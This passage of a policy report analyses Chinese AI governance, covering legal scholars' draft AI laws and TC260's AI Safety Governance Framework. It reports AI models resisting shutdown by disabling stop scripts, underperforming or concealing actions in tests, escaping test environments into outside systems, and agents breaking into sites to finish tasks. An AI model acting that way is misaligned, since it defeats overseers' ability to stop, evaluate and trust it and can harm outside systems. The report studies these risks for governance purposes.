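Except for the one on power-seeking, these red lines closely resemble the one sentence on long-term risks in TC260's testing document for generative AI. TC260 released that document before the Beijing meeting, so its drafters can't have copied the list. Both groups probably drew on the same international research, and some ideas may have spread through the October meeting. Such discussions were still rare. Zhou, Ng and Tse counted eight dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, and only two dealt mainly with frontier safety.

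Yao, Zhang and Xue also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. The article makes the fullest case that people could lose control of AI. It argues that companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals on their own, and that such a system may end up with a goal nobody intended. This could happen because the reward signal (the score a system receives for its performance in training) usually captures only part of what the designers want, or because the system meets situations its training data did not cover. To advance its goal, the system could gain people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself across servers so that nobody could easily shut it down. People could also lose control without any scheming by the system, since companies, governments and armies may hand over important roles to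 AI for efficiency.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that people might irreversibly lose control of AI, which could result in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". They did not estimate how likely this was. They thought AI might surpass humans in many critical areas within that decade or the next, and asked governments to prepare rules that would tighten automatically as AI reached certain milestones. Developers would have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits. Bengio and colleagues also called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

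Tsinghua's school of public policy published the article in Chinese alongside the English. The translators kept the passages on extinction and irreversible loss of control but softened some of the remedies. They rendered a call for governments to be ready to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems as a call to "manage" it (管理), and they left out a call for whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The translation is loose in other places too, so these changes may not have been deliberate, but anyone who relied on the Chinese text saw a milder programme than the one Xue and the others had put their names to.

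A few experts took the warning directly to the political elite. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote in late 2023 for two newspapers that belong to the Central Party School and the Party's propaganda department, warning that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Zhu Songchun gave a speech to delegates of China's top political advisory body that covered routes to AGI, the country's competitive advantages and the risk of losing control. In November 2023 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, acknowledged that loss of control over large models could bring catastrophe, in a paper mostly about information security and fake content. These warnings preceded the Central Committee's July 2024 call for AI safety oversight, but the timing alone does not show that they caused it.

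### The case for putting development first

The doubts on record from these two years are mostly about priorities. Yin Hejun, the science minister, gave the clearest version in an essay for a magazine that the CAC oversees. Yin called AI the "new focus of global great power competition" and wrote that "development is the greatest security". If falling behind is the greatest danger to the country, then holding back research because of a hypothetical future system could make the country less secure, though Yin did not take the argument that far. The minister also supported AI ethics and international cooperation, and asked for "equal emphasis on development and governance". Zhou, Ng and Tse, who summarise the essay, report no claim that severe risks were remote.

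Others showed the same priorities without arguing for them. When Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of AI in March 2024, the public material mentioned safety only briefly, on a presentation slide. Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek published details of how they had trained their new models to follow human intentions or avoid harmful answers, but none reported tests for frontier risks.

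The state-affiliated think tank that called loss of control unlikely in the near term did so later. Outright sceptics may have been more common in 2023 and 2024 than the record suggests, because Concordia AI selected much of that record and officials who thought the subject a distraction had little reason to write about it.

### What legal scholars meant by AGI

Legal scholars had begun to use the term "artificial general intelligence" by 2024, but not all in the same sense. *China's Legal Practices Concerning Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence* (Chen and Chen, 2024) uses it largely for systems that the CAC already regulated. The abstract of the July preprint, *China's Legal Practices for Challenges of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), describes an AGI industry "represented by ChatGPT". Chen and Chen define AGI conventionally, as human-like intelligence that can learn, reason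 and adapt to new environments, and accept that no technology has fully reached it. But their chapter on its challenges has "Generative Artificial Intelligence Technology" in the title and covers research ethics, liability, intellectual property, data security and algorithms. There, "uncontrollability" refers mainly to the difficulty of explaining how an algorithm reaches its results, though they mention in passing that people may find more general AI hard to control.

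One of the journal's reviewers objected that the article "actually concentrates on Generative Artificial Intelligence" and asked for more precise wording. The same reviewer partly confused the two terms by describing generative AI as a major branch of AGI. Chen and Chen replied that they had added explanations to stress that their subject was AGI, and had checked the text for places where readers might mix up the two.

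In *Appraising Regulatory Framework Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Under Digital Humanism*, Cheng and Gong (2024) of Zhejiang University treat ChatGPT and similar models as early forms of AGI that do not yet meet the standard because they fall short of human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. They divide the dangers into general risks (mainly harmful or misleading content), structural risks (such as unemployment and the concentration of power) and "exterminative" risks. The last category includes cyberattacks and crime, as well as the possibility that AGI might develop consciousness and detach itself from human oversight.

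Cheng and Gong's evidence for that possibility is weak. They cite a 2023 test in which a simulated American military drone supposedly killed its operator for getting in the way of its mission, but the US Air Force officer who told the story soon explained that it was a thought experiment. They also call the arrival of AGI inevitable, although they quote experts whose forecasts range from 2028 to several decades away. Still, they distinguish the dangers of existing chatbots from those of future AGI much more clearly than Chen and Chen do.

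This ambiguity makes it hard to measure Chinese ambition or concern by counting mentions of AGI. The count can also depend on the translator. Beijing's 2023 measures promote "Artificial General Intelligence" in the city's own English, "General Artificial Intelligence" in Heide's translation, and "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" in CSET's translation of the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)*, which cites the measures by title. The abbreviation "AGI" occurs 13 times in the city's summary, mostly in connection with ordinary uses of large models, and never in the chapter on supervision. Counting in Chinese avoids the translation problem but leaves the ambiguity. The state-run *Economic Daily* explained the Politburo's phrase as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", without specifying a level of ability.

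Related phrases can inflate the count further. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its officials to coordinate "general large models" with models for particular industries. The ministry was distinguishing all-purpose models from specialised ones, but Johnson presents the instruction as a sign that AGI had reached the core of industrial strategy.

A search for the term also misses important warnings. The Bletchley Declaration and TC260's sentence on self-replicating, deceptive AI do not mention AGI, and Zeng's most quoted remark at the Security Council was about superintelligence. Counting mentions of AGI would therefore tend to overstate official interest in building human-level machines and understate concern about control. Searching for "loss of control" instead would not fully solve the problem. In March 2024 the state-backed news outlet The Paper found that 63 percent of people in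 a poll, most of them under 35, agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control, but it was not clear what the pollsters meant by the phrase.

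## Legal scholars' drafts of an AI law

Since 2023, several groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted AI laws, hoping the government would draw on them when writing its own. The drafts have no legal force, but they show what lawyers close to the government thought a Chinese law on advanced AI could contain. From the start, they included duties missing from the CAC's rules, such as obtaining permits for research.

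### Four groups of drafters

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the first draft in August 2023, two months after the State Council announced plans for an AI law. Zhou Hui, deputy director of its research office on cyber and information law, led the drafting. Another group formed around Zhang Linghan at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL). Its seven drafters came from six universities and CAICT. Scholars at Nanjing University and Zhejiang University published their own proposals in 2026.

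| Date | Group | Text | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | CASS | Model Law 1.0 | Full draft |
| March 2024 | CUPL | Scholars' draft | Full draft |
| April 2024 | CASS | Model Law 2.0 | Full draft |
| March 2025 | CASS | Model Law 3.0 | Full draft |
| Spring 2026 | CASS | Model Law 4.0 | Outline of ten changes |
| Spring 2026 | CUPL | Ten research topics in AI law | Article |
| April 2026 | Nanjing University | AI Basic Law 1.0 | Full draft, 13 pages |
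| October 2026 | Zhejiang University | Expert draft 1.0 | Full draft |

The two texts that are not draft laws contain the strongest language on extreme risks. When Concordia AI covered the CASS outline in April 2026, CASS had not yet released the articles that would turn the outline into legal duties.

### Permits in the 2023 model law

CASS's first version, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), relies on a "negative list" of AI products and services. Under Articles 23 and 24, a company would need a government permit before developing or offering anything on the list. For everything else, the provider would file basic information within ten working days of launch.

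The permit requirement would cover more than the Interim Measures, which exempt research and internal use. A laboratory would have to apply before training a listed model, even if it never meant to release the model. It would need safety staff, an emergency plan and a Chinese citizen in charge. If a later improvement changed the risks, the laboratory would have to apply again.

Zhou Hui's team left the list to a proposed National AI Office, which would write it and publish it at least six months before the law took effect. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI argued in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what the regulators put on the list.

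When deciding whether to list a system, the office would consider how important it was to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained it. These criteria fit a system that controls a power grid or a model that hackers might steal, but they fit a model that deceives its developers less well, because it could cause harm without anyone attacking it.

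Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. These developers would have to manage risks to national security and the public, publish a yearly social responsibility report, and set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders. The draft does not define a foundation model or require tests for particular abilities. Its clearest provision on control, Article 50, requires providers of listed systems to ensure that humans can intervene or take over at any time.

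Serious violations could bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 4 percent of the previous year's revenue. But Zhou Hui's team also proposed relief for companies, including a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial with reduced liability) and exemption from punishment for firms with effective compliance systems.

### Critical and general-purpose AI in the 2024 draft

The CUPL group's draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), sets out a lighter system. It requires a licence only where another law or regulation demands one, and it leaves supervision with the existing ministries, under a new coordinating mechanism, instead of creating a national AI office.

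The scholars' draft applies its strictest duties to "critical AI". Under Article 50, this category mainly covers AI used in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. The foundation model provision would let regulators single out a model for its size and reach, whatever people used it for. None of the CAC's rules does this. The draft leaves the authorities to set the threshold.

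A developer of critical AI would need a dedicated safety department and a named person in charge of it. The developer would have to assess risks at least once a year, report the results, tell users about the dangers it found and keep an emergency plan. Regulators would carry out spot checks and organise emergency drills. These duties resemble good practice in cybersecurity. Article 42 contains the only list of what a risk assessment must cover. The list includes bias, harm to the public or individuals, and ethics review, but not dangerous capabilities.

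Article 77 sets separate rules for 通用人工智能, which CSET's translators translated as "AGI" in that article but "general AI" in Article 94. Developers would have to make it safe through "value alignment and other technical means", test it regularly according to its risks and capabilities, make it easier to explain, and report the test results to the authorities. Article 94 defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields. Many of the large models on sale in 2024 arguably met that definition, so Article 77 could have applied to them straight away.

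Article 95 of the CUPL draft, however, exempts scientific research and "free and open-source AI" without defining either. A company that gave its model away might escape every duty in the draft, including value alignment, however capable the model was. The research exemption also means that the draft would arguably not have applied until research was over, whereas the CASS permit would have applied during research, when a developer might first lose control of a new system.

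### What the scholars proposed in 2026

Zhou Hui's team changed little about the CASS draft's approach to safety in version 3.0. The main addition, according to the twentieth issue of *AI Safety in China*, was protection for whistleblowers who report serious dangers or falsified safety assessments. Companies would need internal reporting channels and could not retaliate. The team kept the licensing system for high-risk uses.

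The outline of version 4.0 goes further. Its fourth point would require developers to manage the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models from design to retirement, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to Concordia AI, the aim is to prevent "systemic and catastrophic crises" caused by a technical loss of control or by one failure setting off others. The sixth point extends the same duties to AI agents.

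The CUPL group makes a similar argument in its article on research topics, which state media circulated widely. It argues that as AI becomes more capable, the risks change from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", including misuse and loss of control. The group wants a legal framework with technical standards for frontier safety, warning and emergency procedures, and rules on who is responsible for extreme harm. The 2024 draft, by contrast, had only one short article on general-purpose AI.

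Nanjing University's draft shows that concern about extreme risks was not universal. Chen Kun, the lead author, wants a short basic law alongside separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector, so the draft leaves most details for later. Article 25 bans uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Article 26 classes a system as high-risk if, for example, it operates critical infrastructure, affects fundamental rights, or has abilities such as mass dissemination or "social mobilization" that could cause systemic risk. The term "social mobilization" comes from the CAC's rules on online opinion. Concordia AI's newsletter summary mentions no provision on deception, self-replication or loss of control, and it probably would have if the draft contained one.

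The Zhejiang draft seems to have started from everyday disputes. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduced it with questions about illustrators whose work companies use to train models, liability for a chatbot's mistakes, and victims of face-swapped videos. Scholars told the magazine that the draft also responded to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Its supporters did not present it as a way to set strict rules for a few frontier models, though a law written to reduce such procedures could still contain them.

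### One developer under the CASS proposals

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to train a large model that is on the negative list and sell an agent built on it. The table compares the company's main duties under CASS's first version with those it would have if CASS added the 2026 changes to version 3.0.

| Stage | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 with the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Obtain a permit | Obtain a licence if the use is high-risk, and assess the risk of a catastrophic crisis |
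| Before launch | Test and assess safety | Also take technical measures against loss of control and cascading failures |
| In use | Keep humans able to take over, and audit every two years | Also monitor the model and the agent for extreme risks |
| An employee finds a hidden danger | May complain to the regulator | May use a protected whistleblower channel |
| After an incident | Fix the problem, tell users and report to the regulator | Also follow emergency procedures designed for extreme risks |

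The 2023 text is easier to enforce. The regulator would have about ten weeks to decide on a complete application. A company with revenue of 2 billion yuan that went ahead without a permit could be fined up to 80 million yuan, although Article 63, which sets that fine, mistakenly cites an article about public enquiries. If the company's model were not on the list, it could start training immediately and file after launch, but the duties on foundation models would still apply.

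The 2026 outline is much clearer about the danger than about what the company must do. It would require the company to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, but Concordia AI's summary gives no test for recognising one, no level of risk at which training must stop and no penalty for continuing. A developer could write a risk assessment, conclude that its model was safe and change nothing. A licence would guard against this only if the officials reviewing the assessment could judge it themselves.

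Zhou Hui argued in an essay that Concordia AI covered in late 2025 that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, and that the State Council should therefore be able to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. Strict conditions would limit this "safety valve" to prevent abuse. Zhou presented it as a further step to take after a comprehensive law passes.

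### An official law without a date

The government has promised an AI law several times, in varying terms. After the State Council announced one in 2023, the NPC's legislative plans became vaguer, and Concordia AI concluded in late 2025 that the law was not an urgent priority. In October 2025, lawmakers added an AI clause, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article imposes no duties on developers, which Concordia AI attributes to its placement in a chapter on what the state itself will promote.

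The promises became firmer in 2026. During the NPC's annual session in March, the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up research on AI legislation that year. The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee both published their annual plans on 11 May, but differed on how urgent the law was. Both plans, as quoted in the *Legal Daily* article *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), describe the law's subject as the "healthy development" of AI.

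In July, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up the law, according to a headline in Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of one of the commission's departments, described a "basic, comprehensive" law to support the whole system, along with separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, Caixin reported. Wang also promised safety standards covering AI's full life cycle, but gave no date for a draft.

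A basic law with more specific laws around it sounds closer to the Nanjing proposal than to CASS's detailed code. This is weak evidence that officials took the idea from Nanjing, because the State Council had already planned both kinds of legislation in May and the arrangement is common in Chinese law. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reports that Wang Hongyu, a senior legislative official, has also signalled new priorities while keeping to earlier policy thinking.

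Even within CASS's law institute, scholars disagree about when China should pass a unified AI law. Zhou Hui considers the present rules fragmented and poorly coordinated, and rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. Zhi Zhenfeng told *Legal Daily* that China should continue with laws for particular fields and pass a unified one when conditions are right. Zhi said lawmakers first needed to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well existing regulation works. In April 2026, one article in state media said conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law, and another called a systematic law "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

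Waiting would still allow for stronger controls. One of Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years is to move algorithm filing and safety assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, when the time is right. This would give a regulator that wanted to delay a dangerous model firmer legal support than the CAC has now, although Zhi also wants legislation to put innovation first.

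### The Supreme People's Court fills some of the gap

Courts have had to decide AI cases without a dedicated law. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published a 24-article opinion to guide them, which it introduced in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The opinion applies existing statutes, including the Civil Code and the Cybersecurity Law, to matters such as cloned voices, self-driving cars and AI inventions.

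Someone who causes harm with AI is liable only if they were at fault, unless a statute imposes liability without fault or presumes fault. For instance, the provider of a chatbot that produces defamatory text by itself becomes liable if it fails to act after the victim notifies it. *People's Daily* explained that the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation with heavy liability while the industry was still young. According to *People's Court Daily*, the court's newspaper, judges may also excuse open-source developers who share a code module free of charge and have openly described its functions and safety risks.

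The scholars' drafts would have been tougher on companies. CASS's first version would make a developer or provider that had neglected its duties pay for the damage unless it could prove that it was not at fault. The CUPL draft would apply the same rule to providers of critical AI. This could matter greatly in a case about a frontier model, because the developer holds the training records and test results that an injured person would need to prove fault. The court could not introduce a presumption of fault for AI in general, because it reads the Civil Code as allowing only a statute to do so.

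Some members of the court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, wanted to restrain developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. *People's Court Daily* reported that the drafters still left several disputed questions open, including whether AI output can be copyrighted and when companies may train on protected works. The rules the court highlighted concern harm to identifiable people and businesses. They give judges no procedure for stopping a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, and a damages claim would be of little use after a catastrophe.

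### How much influence the drafts have

China's privacy law is the best precedent for doubting that the drafts will have much influence. A team of scholars drafted such a law in 2005 at the request of a government office, but the project then stalled for years. By the time lawmakers returned to it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that little of the draft survived in the statute that took effect in 2021. Graham Webster, who recounts this history for DigiChina, also notes that some scholars' drafts feed directly into official bills. AI is changing faster than data protection did, so drafts of an AI law could become outdated sooner, though CASS has kept revising its text.

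The best evidence of the drafts' influence is that China's leaders later used some of the same ideas. Article 51 of the CASS draft of August 2023 would have the regulator set up systems for risk monitoring, warning and emergency response, and Article 63 of the CUPL draft is similar. In April 2025, a Politburo study session called for the same three things. *AI Safety in China* called this one of the most specific mentions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. That September, TC260 published a guide to responding to AI emergencies.

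But the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 had a chapter on monitoring, early warning and emergency response before the scholars wrote their drafts, and the TC260 guide closely follows existing standards for cybersecurity incidents. Both the drafters and the Politburo's staff could have taken the idea from cybersecurity rules. Scholars also take ideas from officials. CASS's 2023 draft repeats much of the Interim Measures' list of forbidden content, and its 2026 outline uses the three terms a year after the Politburo did.

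A stronger reason to take the drafts seriously is who worked on them. Cheng Ying, one of the CUPL drafters, is an engineer at CAICT, which tests models and helps write standards. In 2025, Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan wrote an article in *Science* with colleagues including staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argued for simpler rules, perhaps through a single AI law, but also for more caution with frontier models and better evidence from developers that their safety measures work. Concordia AI took the article as a sign that influential advisers want both to encourage innovation and to limit extreme risks.

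These connections give the scholars access to officials and companies, but do not show that anyone adopts their proposals. They also make agreement among the drafts less significant. By spring 2026, the CUPL group was inviting outside experts who had helped write the CASS model law, so the two groups' warnings of extreme risks, made within a few weeks of each other, were not independent.

If an official bill included one of the drafts' more distinctive ideas, that would be much stronger evidence of the scholars' influence than another reference to early warning, because officials could not so easily have found the idea in older Chinese cybersecurity laws. These ideas include a permit before training, stricter duties for models above a computing threshold, protection for AI whistleblowers and a power to suspend research. None of them appears in Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, the 2026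 legislative plans or Wang Ruomeng's description of the future law. So far, the scholars have probably influenced the range of options officials discuss more than what officials decide.

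## The AI Safety Governance Framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official Chinese account of how AI might escape human control. The committee first published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The framework is official, unlike the legal scholars' drafts, but it is not legally binding. The committee could therefore describe dangers before anyone had decided what developers must do about them.

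### Who wrote the three versions

TC260 issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) in its own name on 9 September 2024, with the stated aim of implementing the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. CNCERT joined TC260 in releasing version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, but in the state media article *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, Lin (2025) wrote that "the Chinese government" had drafted it with research organisations and leading companies.

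TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of the institutions that worked on it, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a think tank under the CAC, and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. It mentions the other research institutes and companies only as a group. The CAC's own organisations therefore had a visible part in the drafting, beyond the general guidance the CAC had given before.

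The first version of the framework had already led to domestic standards, so Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. This makes its warnings harder to dismiss as diplomacy, though the official English translations show that TC260 also wanted foreign readers. Version 2.0 was also launched at a domestic event, China's annual cybersecurity week, which TC260 chose for all the recent launches. Sheehan and Singer point out that Beijing could have presented it at the United Nations a week later. Beijing instead used the UN meetings to promote a plan for spreading AI through the world's economies.

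Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a less flattering explanation for the yearly updates: the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding law after its generative AI rules, and the framework let it keep its influence with little effort. The CAC has since issued binding rules on AI companions, but it still leaves the most severe risks to the framework.

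### How TC260 pairs risks with remedies

Version 1.0 lists 26 risks. Thirteen come from the technology itself, such as opaque algorithms, poisoned training data and flaws in computing infrastructure. The other 13 come from how people use AI, and range from false information to "cognitive warfare". TC260 then proposes technical countermeasures for developers and operators, followed by broader governance measures such as incident reporting, staff training and international cooperation. A table at the end matches each risk with its remedies. The framework also includes separate guidelines for developers, service providers, organisations in sensitive sectors and the general public.

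This method works well for familiar problems. For training data that might be false or biased, for instance, the table points developers to a recommendation to use lawful, accurate and diverse sources and filter out bad material. The recommendations fit the severe risks much less well, as these examples from the table show.

| Risk in version 1.0 | Technical countermeasure |
|---|---|
| False, biased or poisoned training data | Use lawful, accurate and diverse sources, and filter the data |
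| Foreign export controls cut off chips or software | Consider supply chain security, track flaws and repair them |
| People use AI to help make weapons of mass destruction | Limit services to their intended purpose and trace who uses them |
| People use AI for cyberattacks | Protect the model from interference and tampering |
| AI tries to seize control from humans | Give AI systems in key sectors effective emergency controls |

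The remedy for cyberattacks protects models from tampering, but a hacker can misuse a model that nobody has tampered with. The remedy for AI seizing control covers government departments, critical infrastructure and services that affect public safety, so it would not apply to a new model in a developer's laboratory. TC260 assigned the same measure to AI's disruption of jobs and the traditional social order. The drafters seem to have added the most extreme risk to an existing cybersecurity method without working out a specific remedy for it.

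Later versions of the framework kept the method. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, version 2.0 kept the overall structure and added more detail to every part. It also introduced a third group of risks, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society. The official English text grew from fewer than 30 pages in version 1.0 to about 80 in version 3.0.

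### Loss of control becomes a present problem

In version 1.0, loss of control is the last of the 26 risks, at the end of a short list of ethical problems. TC260 gave it one sentence, saying that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, "attempting to seize control from humans". The official English version says "there is a risk" of this, but the Chinese is more cautious. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, paraphrases the original as saying this "could not be ruled out".

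The sentence does not explain why a machine would do any of this. By mentioning self-awareness, TC260 also tied the danger to a kind of AI that nobody had built, so companies could easily set the warning aside. Elsewhere in the same version, "loss of control" refers to more ordinary failures, such as a power or transport system failing because of misuse or an outside attack.

In version 2.0, TC260 expanded the scenario, writing that AI might suddenly become far more intelligent than people expected, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Such a leap would leave little time to notice the danger and respond. Loss of control had previously appeared at the end of a list, but TC260 now also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the principles meant to guide the rest of the framework.

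The remedies also became more concrete. Sheehan and Singer found a new appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control. People should keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system, and operators should have "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These are sensible protections against a system that malfunctions but still obeys a command to stop.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model pursuing a task may depart from expected behaviour by taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or by getting around its protections. The model may also deceive its testers, hide its capabilities or refuse a user's instructions. Gaining outside resources was the first step of the takeover scenario in 2024. TC260 now lists it among the technical weaknesses of models, in the same group as hallucinations (confident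 answers that are false).

The explanation has also changed. In this passage, a model breaks rules because doing so helps it finish its task, and it need not be conscious or want power. This explanation, which engineers can test, is close to the argument Bengio and colleagues made in *Science* in 2024.

TC260 supports the warning with a box of examples from what it calls industry reports:

- Some models received an instruction to shut down and kept working, after changing or disabling the script that would have stopped them.
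- Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores used flaws in the test environment to break out of it, and then entered real computer systems outside.

The committee names no models or companies and doesn't say how often any of this happened. The third example resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. TC260 relied on such reports, so the box is better evidence of what Chinese officials find credible than of how common the behaviour is.

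If models behave differently in tests, the CAC's filing tests would also be less informative. TC260 comes close to admitting this, writing that such behaviour challenges the "effectiveness" of safety evaluation and people's ability to control and interrupt AI.

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 also says that AI has already begun to show an accelerating trend of optimising and recursively improving itself, with each improvement helping to produce the next. In 2024 the committee had treated self-improvement as a future possibility. It now asks whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed what people can predict and control, and says the question deserves "attention and vigilance".

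Two changes to the principles are almost as important. Version 1.0 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By version 3.0, the list also includes threats to human survival and development. The committee also proposes only to study consensus rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and does not say what the rules might contain or who would have to agree to them.

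The principle on preventing loss of control (失控) now begins with a narrower problem, agents whose behaviour goes wrong. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and repeats the demand that AI always remain under human control, which Xi had made again that July. TC260 therefore still applies the term both to an office assistant that deletes the wrong files and to a system that nobody can stop, without tying every use to a single theory of machine takeover.

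TC260's technical document of February 2024 had already mentioned deception, self-replication and self-modification, in the sentence that the committee later dropped from the national standard. Version 1.0 included self-replication but left out the other two. Version 3.0 adds the judgement that some of this behaviour is already happening.

### Weapons and the knowledge to make them

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework already warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This is the usual concern about CBRN misuse, except that TC260 lists missiles and does not mention radiological weapons. The risk does not depend on AI disobeying anyone.

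Version 2.0 explains more clearly how the knowledge might spread. Sheehan and Singer call it perhaps the most detailed Chinese government acknowledgement that modern models inevitably acquire some knowledge with both civilian and military uses in training. TC260 warned that extremists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up documents while preparing its answer.

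The proposed remedy hardly changed. Sheehan and Singer quote a recommendation in version 2.0 to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training, but version 1.0 already said nearly the same thing. Filtering training data may make a model less helpful to someone building a weapon, but it does little about retrieval, because the system can still find the missing information after training. A developer would also need to restrict the documents the system can search and test what it does with them.

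Even in version 1.0, TC260's table listed filtering as a remedy for bad training data and data leaks, not for weapons misuse. For weapons misuse, it recommended limits on services and better tracing of users. Tracing is practical when people use a model through a company's website, but much harder once they can run the model on their own computers.

Biological risk has stayed on the agenda. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) lists it alongside loss of control among the dangers that the latest framework recognises. Lee, who works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technological competition, doubts that the Chinese experts who worry most about such dangers have much institutional power.

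### From promoting open models to warning about them

Version 1.0 treats openness mainly as a solution. TC260 recommended making AI technology available under open-source terms and developing chips, frameworks and software jointly, so that China would depend less on any one supplier. It also noted that a flaw in a foundation model could spread to products built on it, but that can happen with any shared model, open or closed. TC260 did not discuss what criminals might do with downloaded weights.

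By September 2025 Chinese companies were releasing many open-weight models, and version 2.0 addressed the risks of these models directly. Sheehan and Singer consider this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of those risks. The committee warned that defects in an open model could spread to the many products developers build on it, and that open foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Its countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer rightly find that unsatisfying, because assessing inherited flaws would not stop someone from deliberately retraining a model for crime.

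TC260 compares open and closed models more fully in version 3.0. An unsafe open release is hard to undo, mainly because anyone who has the model may be able to remove, weaken or bypass its safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy already in circulation. The committee finds different faults with closed models. Their developers design the safety rules alone, outsiders cannot easily inspect them, and users cannot adjust them to their needs.

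Both sets of complaints are fair, but those about open models are more serious in an emergency, because the maker of a closed model can at least change its service or switch it off. The comparison also suits Chinese industry, which relies heavily on open models and competes with American companies that keep their best models closed.

Version 3.0 also includes advice for people who download and use open models. In a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said that the framework had specified prohibited acts and drawn "red lines" for them. Because the framework is voluntary, these red lines are warnings, and a user who crosses one breaks the law only if another rule forbids the act.

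### The attacker may be the AI itself

The framework's treatment of cyberattacks has changed more than its treatment of any other risk. In 2024 TC260 described AI as a tool that could help people find weaknesses in software, crack passwords and write malicious code or deceptive emails. It also mentioned AI-designed cyber weapons in the passage on weapons of mass destruction, and in both passages it was a person who chose to attack.

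Version 3.0 has a separate category for AI's effect on cybersecurity, with three parts:

- *The spread of attack skills.* People with little expertise can order complex attacks in everyday language, or build weapons that attack without supervision.
- *Weak defences.* Traditional protection looks for known patterns of attack, so it may fail against AI that keeps changing its methods. Countries and organisations with less advanced AI could fall behind.
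- *Attacks that nobody ordered.* An agent with a legitimate task may decide to break into a computer system because that helps it succeed. TC260 warns that a severe case could cause a large incident without any warning.

The last part connects cybersecurity with loss of control. Suppose a company asks an agent to collect prices from its suppliers, and one supplier's website blocks it. A poorly restricted agent might exploit a weakness in the site to copy the prices, even though nobody asked for a crime and no extremist or foreign spy was involved. Checking the user's request for bad intentions would find none, so the company would need to limit what the agent can access and monitor what it does.

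TC260 again cites recent tests, writing that advanced models have repeatedly carried out multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of their test environments and connected to outside networks. Attackers can use these abilities even if AI never tries to escape human control, so this part of the framework will probably interest regulators and companies that find the takeover scenario far-fetched.

### Grading a system by its risk

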